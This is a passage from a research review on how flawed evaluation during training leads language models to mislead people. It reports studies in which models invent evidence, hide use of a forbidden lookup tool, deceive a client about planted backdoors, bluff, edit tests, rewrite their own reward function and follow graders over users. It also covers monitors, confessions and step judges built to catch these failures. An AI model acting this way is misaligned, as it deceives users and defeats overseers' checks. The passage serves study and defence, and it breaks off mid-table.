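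The training used three reward signals. For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they first observed how people checked them. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as evaluators matched each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

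For the main results, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues screened out candidates who performed badly in practice rounds, paid more for correct verdicts, and did not tell evaluators which version of a model they were judging.

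| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators called correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise in this rate. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

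The evaluators tried just as hard after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading settings and 90% in programming, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness then improved, and false positives rose much less than under the other rewards. The flaws in the reward, and not just reinforcement learning itself, were therefore an important cause.

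### What made wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and contained subtler errors of cause and effect. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked the quotation.

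The trained programming model often produced faulty programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original's error. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on tests than on reading the code. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One would expect this from a reward that depends on two easy tests.

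Wen and colleagues tried a method that had used another model's internal activity to identify its deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly. The method did little better than guessing on programs from their own trained model.

### Limited time for people, missing information for the reward model

The readers could see the whole passage, and the programmers could run any test they liked. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions from the same passages. The evaluators were therefore limited more by time than by missing information.

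The formal definitions can still describe the result. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a model's approval rate is J_obs and its rate of correct outputs is J. Approvals of wrong outputs make up Ē+. Since both approval and Ē+ rose, the trained models show deceptive inflation relative to the untrained ones. But the theorem did not guarantee this outcome, because training maximised a stand-in for approval rather than these evaluators' approval. The evaluators' observations were also not deterministic, since two people who test the same program differently see different evidence. The programming reward fits the theory more closely, because it acts like an evaluator who sees only two test results.

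In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that information was also missing from the training setup for the reading task. During training, the reward models saw the question, the two options and the model's response but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward mainly by making its argument more convincing.

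Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. In roughly the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Access to the full passage therefore accounts for most of the gain, while some other change stopped the decline.

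Wen's team replied in the critique's LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had withheld the passage to simulate judges with too little time to check a long text, and that shortening texts is common when computing power is limited. But withholding the passage exaggerates the problem here, because someone with three minutes can look up one or two claims, while the reward model could look up none.

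The critique weakens the case that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but not the case that training on a partial view does. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so they could not tell whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. In the programming task, they found that the model received about a third of the prompts in shortened form and that a limit on its output may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger one, although it rests on only ten evaluators.

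### Overseeing a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants, most with intermediate Python skills, each complete six short programming tasks with an agent that edited their code directly. In two tasks, the agent's first solution was correct; in two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail; and in the other two, it contained a "silent defect" that passed the checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. Once the checks passed, they decided for themselves when they were satisfied enough to move on.

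Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though finding and repairing an error itself takes time.

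In one task, the program had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this defect. Testing a charge of 50 with a refund of 50 would reveal it, because the program would return 50 instead of 0. Participants checked more than the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes.

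Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite the study as showing that people ran generic checks instead of generating diagnostic evidence. This description is incomplete, since participants did generate such evidence in almost half of the tasks and misread it in five of them.

Access to the code and freedom to keep checking were not enough, because participants also had to think of the right test and understand its result. Skill seems to have mattered, since the six beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. Feedback may have helped too. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks revealed more and they interpreted the results better. Practice could also explain some of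 this improvement. The overall fix rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Participants' suspicion may also have depended on what the agent had just done. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it complicates the formal model, which treats the evaluator's belief about a given observation as fixed. It would also mean that an agent that usually succeeds faces less scrutiny when it fails silently.

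Nobody trained the agent on the participants' decisions. Doing so would have created an incentive to hide errors, similar to the one in the CUDA example, because participants had to deal with visible failures before they could move on but accepted most silent ones.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

Even a careful evaluator cannot check what has not happened yet. A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own claims influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see the outcome, or a simulation of it, before they give feedback.

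In the main task, a chatbot sees the features and prices of three products, and a customer with a particular requirement has to ask it about them. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television is $1,000 and the customer pays $1,250 for another suitable one, the purchase is worth 0.8.

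A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the training feedback. With immediate feedback, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of its customers' decisions averaged −0.71, which was worse than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when none did. With hindsight feedback, the average rating fell to 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18.

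Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each participant questioned one version, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True value | Regret rate |
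|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the worse chatbot slightly higher than the better one. Training on these immediate ratings would therefore not have favored the better chatbot. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 roughly measures how much participants had overrated the first chatbot, on their own scale.

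Hindsight helps evaluators only with facts that the outcome reveals. Buyers in this study learned whether their product was suitable, but not whether a cheaper one would have done as well. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have marked down a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable. The same limit would apply to an agent that works on a computer. Users soon discover a missing CUDA installation, but they may not notice a security flaw until someone exploits it.

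Liang and colleagues prove that waiting longer brings feedback closer to what an evaluator would say if they knew every consequence. If the evaluator sees N steps of the aftermath and values them correctly, the unseen remainder can change the difference between two returns by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Decisions with distant consequences therefore need a long wait or a simulation.

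An inaccurate simulation can still be useful. Liang and colleagues point out that if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't raise its score by distorting the forecast. When they used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, the true value was still positive, at 0.12. But the simulator needs a source of facts other than the agent's account. The shopping task had one because the researchers knew every product's features. If an agent's edited log were the only record of its work, a simulation based on that log would repeat its omissions.

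### How the designs differ

| Study | Human evaluators | What they could see | Main obstacle | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 | Passage, answer and argument | Three minutes per answer | A model rewarded by learned judgments made without the passage |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 | Problem, program and results of their own tests | Ten minutes per program | A model rewarded for passing two simple tests |
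| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Requirements, code, checks and results of their own tests | Finding and interpreting a revealing test | Nothing; they planted the defects |
| Liang and colleagues | 200 | The chatbot's answers, then the outcome for buyers | Hidden product details and an unknown outcome | Chatbots rewarded by a simulated evaluator |

Only the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues can show an effect of training, and both used a substitute for human evaluators to supply the reward. Liang and colleagues trained entirely on a model's judgments, so their human study tests whether the resulting behaviour misleads people, not whether human feedback would have produced it. Wen and colleagues used substitutes that were closer to human judgment, but two of them had less information than the people they stood in for. Dissanayake and colleagues studied people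 working with an agent, but on single functions that took minutes to check rather than on a long series of actions.

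## Training experiments with language-model agents

Several teams have trained language models on scores that leave out part of how the work was done, then examined what the models learned. Most used automated evaluators and compared the same model before and after training, or under two different rewards.

In an early experiment from 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks whose rewards became progressively easier to game. In one task, a model altered a checklist that its evaluator relied on. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), models trained on such a series sometimes rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining the models to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. Because the series was artificial,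 the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training would lead to this behavior.

### A forbidden shortcut and a guilty secret

Li and colleagues trained three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on three tasks. In the search task, the agent answers factual questions by searching the web and must state its sources. It can also call a tool named "Insider Lookup" that returns the correct answer, but its documentation forbids using it for public searches. In the shopping task, the agent has a catalogue of 1.18 million products and must buy one that fits a customer's request. Two tools would make this much easier, but the documentation reserves them for human analysts.

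In the role-play task, the agent reads a private work log of something harmful it supposedly did, such as deliberately leaving back doors in a client's website. The client, who doesn't know about the back doors, asks why the site was hacked.

| Task | What the evaluator scored | What the score left out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether the answer was correct | Which tools the agent used and which sources it stated |
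| Shopping | The product's category, attributes, options and price | Which tools the agent used |
| Role-play | The helpfulness and safety of the response | Nothing by design, since the reward model received the work log, the agent's reasoning and its answer |

Li and colleagues first rewarded task success alone. The table compares each agent before and after this training.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
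|---|---|---|---|
| Search: used the forbidden lookup | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 100% |
| Search: used it without disclosing it | 0.1% → 14.6% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0% → 5.2% |
| Search: correct without the lookup | 15.8% → 0% | 27.6% → 0% | 33.2% → 0% |
| Shopping: restricted calls per attempt | 5.17 → 1.02 | 1.52 → 1.05 | 1.38 → 1.16 |
| Role-play: deception rate | 88.3% → 93.4% | 80.9% → 76.7% | 69.0% → 30.9% |

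The search task shows the predicted failure most clearly. The agents almost never used the lookup before training and almost always used it afterwards, so the training caused the habit. The score accurately measured whether the answers were correct, but not how the agents had found them.

The agents were open about most of their use of the lookup. In 5–15% of cases, the agent used the lookup but credited its answer to ordinary search. The score did not directly reward this, because the stated sources did not affect it. Qwen3-4B concealed roughly one in nine of its lookups before training and one in fourteen afterwards, though rounding makes the first figure imprecise. Concealed use therefore seems to have risen mainly because the agents used the lookup much more often.

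Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but their results for the other two tasks are more mixed. In the shopping task, every agent made fewer calls to restricted tools after training, but this was hardly restraint, since almost no purchases succeeded without such a tool before or after training. Gemma averaged 1.02 of these calls per attempt after training, with very little variation, which suggests that it used a restricted tool once in nearly every attempt. But all three agents had used these tools before training, so training did not create the habit.

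In role-play, deception fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and by more than half for Qwen3-8B. The larger model's confession rate rose from 31% to 87%, although it still often described a malicious motive as innocent. These improvements make sense if the evaluator had the relevant facts and could reward honesty. But Gemma became slightly more deceptive, even though its reward model also received the whole record.

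One possible reason is that Gemma confessed only 0.4% of the time before training. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model were equally likely to confess in every answer, only about 3% of Gemma's groups of eight would contain a confession to reinforce, compared with about 95% of Qwen3-8B's. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it fits Qwen3-4B less well, since about half of its groups would have contained a confession. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in simple grid worlds, where models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had come across the safe strategy.

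### How well a bluff has to pay

The forbidden lookup always returned the right answer, so it was bound to be rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training favours a bluff over an honest attempt that might fail. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the model is rewarded for answering "correct" without any check.

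Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample is valid. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b for certain and the honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr/b > 1.

One of the coding models had a p of 0.735 before training. If a valid counterexample earns a reward of 1, the rule predicts that this model will learn to bluff when the unchecked answer earns more than 0.735. The answer "correct" gets the same score regardless of what the model did before giving it, as does the log that mentions only the drivers in the CUDA example.

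Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed in a run that started above the threshold. Runs that started below it sometimes recovered because training improved the model's honest attempts. To isolate this effect, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate as the checker did at the start. In a logic task with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker recovered, giving the honest answer 68–85% of the time, and all four trained with the lottery collapsed. The difference arose because getting better at finding evidence increased a model's reward under the checker but not under the lottery.

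The simple rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. Rewarding the answer "correct" on those programs also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy ones. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures this pull, and p̃ is the current success rate, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both answers. The pull is strong at first and weakens as the model settles on its answers for correct programs. Models just above the threshold therefore became less honest before they recovered. On code, their honesty fell almost to zero.

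Rewarding honest answers much more led to a different error. When pr/b was 3, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. It worked better to keep the reward for honesty high until the honest attempts improved, and then reduce it. In the harder logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction. At the same ratio, models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% honest and recovered to no more than 47%.

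In one logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still recover the right answer after the model's honesty had collapsed. The model had kept the information but stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded an answer they could have checked, so their experiments show the effects of such a reward but don't measure how common such rewards are.

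### Admissions that the reward ignores

A reward for task success may not depend on whether the agent admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They took a small model that had already learned to admit failures and trained it 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions.

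The trained models solved 34–49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they disclosed ranged from 26% to 90%. The average disclosure rate was 63%, compared with 68% before training. Ten models disclosed more failures than the original and ten disclosed fewer. Training therefore made the disclosure rate unpredictable but did not consistently raise or lower it. In another test, ten runs continued from the same halfway point and differed only in later random choices, yet their final disclosure rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

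Part of the reason may be that admissions appear only in failed answers, so penalizing those answers during training also discourages the admissions. Exempting admissions from this penalty raised disclosure by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger tests did not show that it reliably reduced the variation in disclosure. A penalty for drifting from the original model on failed answers made disclosure more consistent, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

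This makes the search results of Li and colleagues harder to interpret, because their score also didn't depend on whether the agent disclosed the lookup. If disclosure varied as much between their training runs, the difference between 5% and 15% could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the jump in forbidden lookups, because the lookup directly raised the reward and the jump occurred in all three models.

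### A monitor that trains alongside the agent

Li and colleagues' remedy is to add a second model, called the monitor, that reads the whole trajectory. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task and receives the usual reward.
2. The monitor reports no problem or makes an accusation. An accusation must quote the agent's behaviour and the evidence against it, and explain in one sentence how the evidence supports the charge.
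3. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record. A third model, the verifier, then judges whether they support the accusation and gives a score from −1 to 1.
4. The monitor receives this score as its reward. If the score is positive, the agent pays a penalty of λ times the score.

The monitor trains faster than the agent, so that it can keep up with new forms of deception. The verifier stays fixed.

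Li and colleagues analyse this as a game. At equilibrium, the monitor gives the highest-scoring report it can on every possible trajectory, and the agent cannot do better by changing its policy. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is honest if at least one of the truly best policies is honest and the penalty outweighs the gain from misleading the evaluator.

Li and colleagues argue that when task rewards run from 0 to 1, any λ above 1 is enough to deter deception. This assumes that the monitor exposes every deception and the verifier gives each accusation the full score. If cheating raises the reward from 0 to 1 and the agent receives the full penalty only 76% of the time, λ has to exceed about 1.3.

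The guarantee can still hold when the verifier makes mistakes, provided its expected score is always off by less than half the score for a correct accusation. Suppose a correct accusation scores 1. On an honest trajectory, reporting no problem should score 0 and inventing one should score −1. Errors of 0.4 could change these scores to −0.4 and −0.6, so the honest report would still score higher. Errors of 0.6 could change them to −0.6 and −0.4, and the monitor would then learn to make false accusations. The penalty must also be large enough to deter deception despite these errors.

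Li and colleagues estimated the verifier's error at 0.18 to 0.49 in the three versions of the system, with the highest estimate just under the limit of 0.5. Each estimate is twice the verifier's average rate of false rejection or false approval, whichever is larger. But the theorem needs a limit that holds for every trajectory and accusation. Even if the average error is low, a monitor could learn to repeat one kind of false accusation that the verifier accepts. The researchers also prove that training reaches an equilibrium in an idealised game, but say that convergence in practice remains an open problem.

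### Results against fixed monitors

For search and shopping, Li and colleagues started from agents that had already learned to succeed through task reward alone, so the remedy had to undo an existing habit. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training method | Role-play: deception | Search: correct without the lookup | Shopping: success without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |
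| Added general safety training | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent monitors itself | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor, accusation with evidence | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Trained monitor | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| Trained monitor, weaker model | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The trained monitor did best in all three tasks, with all three agents. In shopping, it beat the best alternative by an average of about 40 percentage points, but that lead came mostly from the two smaller agents. For Qwen3-8B, the lead was only about 5 points, within the margin of error. General safety training helped in role-play but had no effect on the forbidden lookup.

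In role-play, Qwen3-8B was more deceptive after training with either fixed monitor than after training with task reward alone. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed monitor catches straightforward deception at first, but the agent eventually produces a deceptive answer that the monitor misses. Because that answer isn't penalized, training makes similar answers more common. In the search task, Qwen3-4B's undisclosed lookups rose from 7.4% under task reward alone to 24% and 48.5% under the two fixed monitors. This is better evidence of pressure to conceal than the original rise to 7.4%. However, Gemma's undisclosed lookups nearly disappeared under the verdict-only monitor, while it continued to use the lookup openly.

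The fixed monitor that had to give evidence used the same format and verifier as the trained one, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. When Li and colleagues removed the verifier's check on quotations, the verifier approved about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to the forbidden lookup almost every time. The agent did the same when they stopped the verifier from reasoning before scoring, because the verifier then rejected 87% of the valid accusations.

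In the weaker-monitor test, an older three-billion-parameter model monitored Qwen3-8B. The monitor caught less at first and needed more updates, but the agent ended up about as honest. This is encouraging for supervising strong agents with weaker ones, but the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, as large as the agent. The test shows that a weaker model can find evidence for a stronger one to judge, but not whether the whole system could be weaker than the agent.

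The monitor also needs a complete and trustworthy record. In these tasks the record was short, and the documentation stated plainly which tools were off limits. The role-play secrets were events the researchers had written into a prompt, not things the agent had done. Another model judged how deceptive the answers were and agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

### Confessions with a separate reward

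An alternative is to ask the agent what it did wrong and reward it for telling the truth. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to follow their main answer with a "confession" that states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the main answer.

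*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly, even if the task judge and the confession judge are both imperfect. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the task judge, cheating earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also trick the confession judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Getting an honest confession accepted should be easier than solving the task, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated, and the judge then needs to check only that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

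Barak and colleagues describe a test in which the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both its answer and its confession. The model learned to trick the judge by labelling sentences with the required word count when the real count was different. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. There was no matching run without the confession reward, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement in confessions that reward caused.

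Researchers later compared confessions from before and after training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When a model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say that this made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, training made little difference. Results seemed to get worse on one test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because models admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that they had done so to avoid a high score. The model had already confessed fairly well before training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after, so training may have made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

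The argument for confessions is strongest when the agent knows what it did wrong and can prove it. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure caused by confusion than one caused by intentional misbehaviour. A model might also answer honestly about the objectives it lists but never mention a problem that nobody asked about. In some tests, a monitor that read the confession detected more than a monitor that read the model's reasoning, but in many tests the confession monitor did worse.

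Related work suggests that honest reporting can spread beyond the cases used in training. *Split Personality Training* describes an earlier project in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals. Confession training could in theory make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. The paper's own method avoids this by keeping the honest persona in a separate set of weights, which are switched off while the main model works, so training the persona cannot change the main model's behaviour.

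Confessions and monitors give the agent different incentives. Confessing doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has less reason to hide what it did, but it still earns the original reward for cheating. A monitor's penalty removes that reward but gives the agent a reason to avoid being caught.

### Whether training makes models follow the grader

Both remedies add another evaluator, and a model might learn to please that one too. Some models already reason about how their work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' beliefs about scoring affect what they do. It calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes an automated grader rewards.

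Reward-seeking is hard to measure when the grader and the users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much more often a model used a style when the grader supposedly preferred it than when users did.

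Using two opposing preferences matters because a model told only the grader's preference might assume that users share that preference. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but in three of four tests the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then examined four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more often when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

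Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke its promise if the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so reading them had not taught it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

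Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. In one coding evaluation, the average shift was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2 for its original version.

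If the invented documents changed only the intended beliefs, they caused the differences between copies of the same model. The evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in o3 is less direct, because it comes from comparing stages of one training run. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for the change. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The researchers did not vary how much the grader could see, so their results do not show whether letting the grader see more during training would have made o3 less inclined to follow it.

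## Tests of automated judges shown the final reply or every step

Models acting as judges now supply much of the feedback on agents' work. Judges that see every step can catch faults that the final reply doesn't reveal, but they also overlook evidence they have been given.

### A support desk with known faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, and then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case. The agent's reply may claim only what the record supports. The software does not enforce this procedure, so the agent can issue a refund without checking eligibility.

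The test set has 400 trajectories. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi made the other 300 by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it, with 50 for each of six faults.

| Fault | What the agent does | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a made-up product code | No |
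| Skipped check | Issues a refund without confirming eligibility | No |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the full price when the check authorised less | No |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating, and sends a holding message | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false claim to the reply, such as that a replacement is on its way | Yes |

The same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model served as both an outcome-only judge and a step judge. The outcome-only judge received the request and the final reply, and was to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. The step judge received every thought, tool call and result, and had to check each step against the procedure.

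### Why catching faults is not the same as detecting them

Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the outcome-only judge received the same text for each of these faulty runs as for the correct run it came from and could not have detected the fault. Its recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged, still ranged from 34% to 76% across the four faults, which makes the judge look partly successful.

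Mohammadi therefore uses *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. For example, the outcome-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 wrong-tool runs and 17 of their 50 originals, so its paired discrimination was 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. It flagged all 50 early-stop runs and 17 of their originals, which gives 1.00 − 0.34 = 0.66.

| Fault | Outcome-only judge: faulty runs and originals flagged | Discrimination | Step judge: faulty runs and originals flagged | Discrimination |
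|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 17 and 17 of 50 | 0 | 50 and 0 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 50 and 17 of 50 | 0.66 | 48 and 0 of 50 | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 25 and 17 of 50 | 0.16 | 9 and 0 of 50 | 0.18 |

The outcome-only judge's recall varied because it flagged refunds more often than most escalations. It flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 that escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Wrong amounts can occur only in refund cases, so the judge's recall on that fault was high (76%). When Mohammadi reran the judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four faults fell to 20–26% and discrimination stayed at zero. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step, which gave it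 99% recall and no discrimination.

Sorting faults by seriousness does not solve the problem. The outcome-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the others. Subtracting the rate at which it flagged the correct originals lowers these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points. All of the remaining detection came from two kinds of fault, early stops and invented promises.

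As with the robot hand, training on this judge's scores would give an agent no reason to check eligibility before issuing a refund, and would favour skipping the check if checking carried any penalty.

### What the step judge missed

The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 59% of the judge's flags would be right.

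The step judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, although it could have caught them by checking the record it was given. In one reply, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge rated all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its misses, its explanation mentioned the invented claim and accepted it. It caught all eight uses of one sentence promising an apology voucher, but only one of the other 42 promises.

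### What a judge sees and what it is told to check

The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they were shown. Mohammadi published predictions, then tested all four combinations on the 14-billion-parameter model to separate the two effects. The table gives paired discrimination for two groups of faults.

| What the judge saw | What it was told to do | Faults that left the reply unchanged | Invented promises | Correct runs flagged |
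|---|---|---|---|---|
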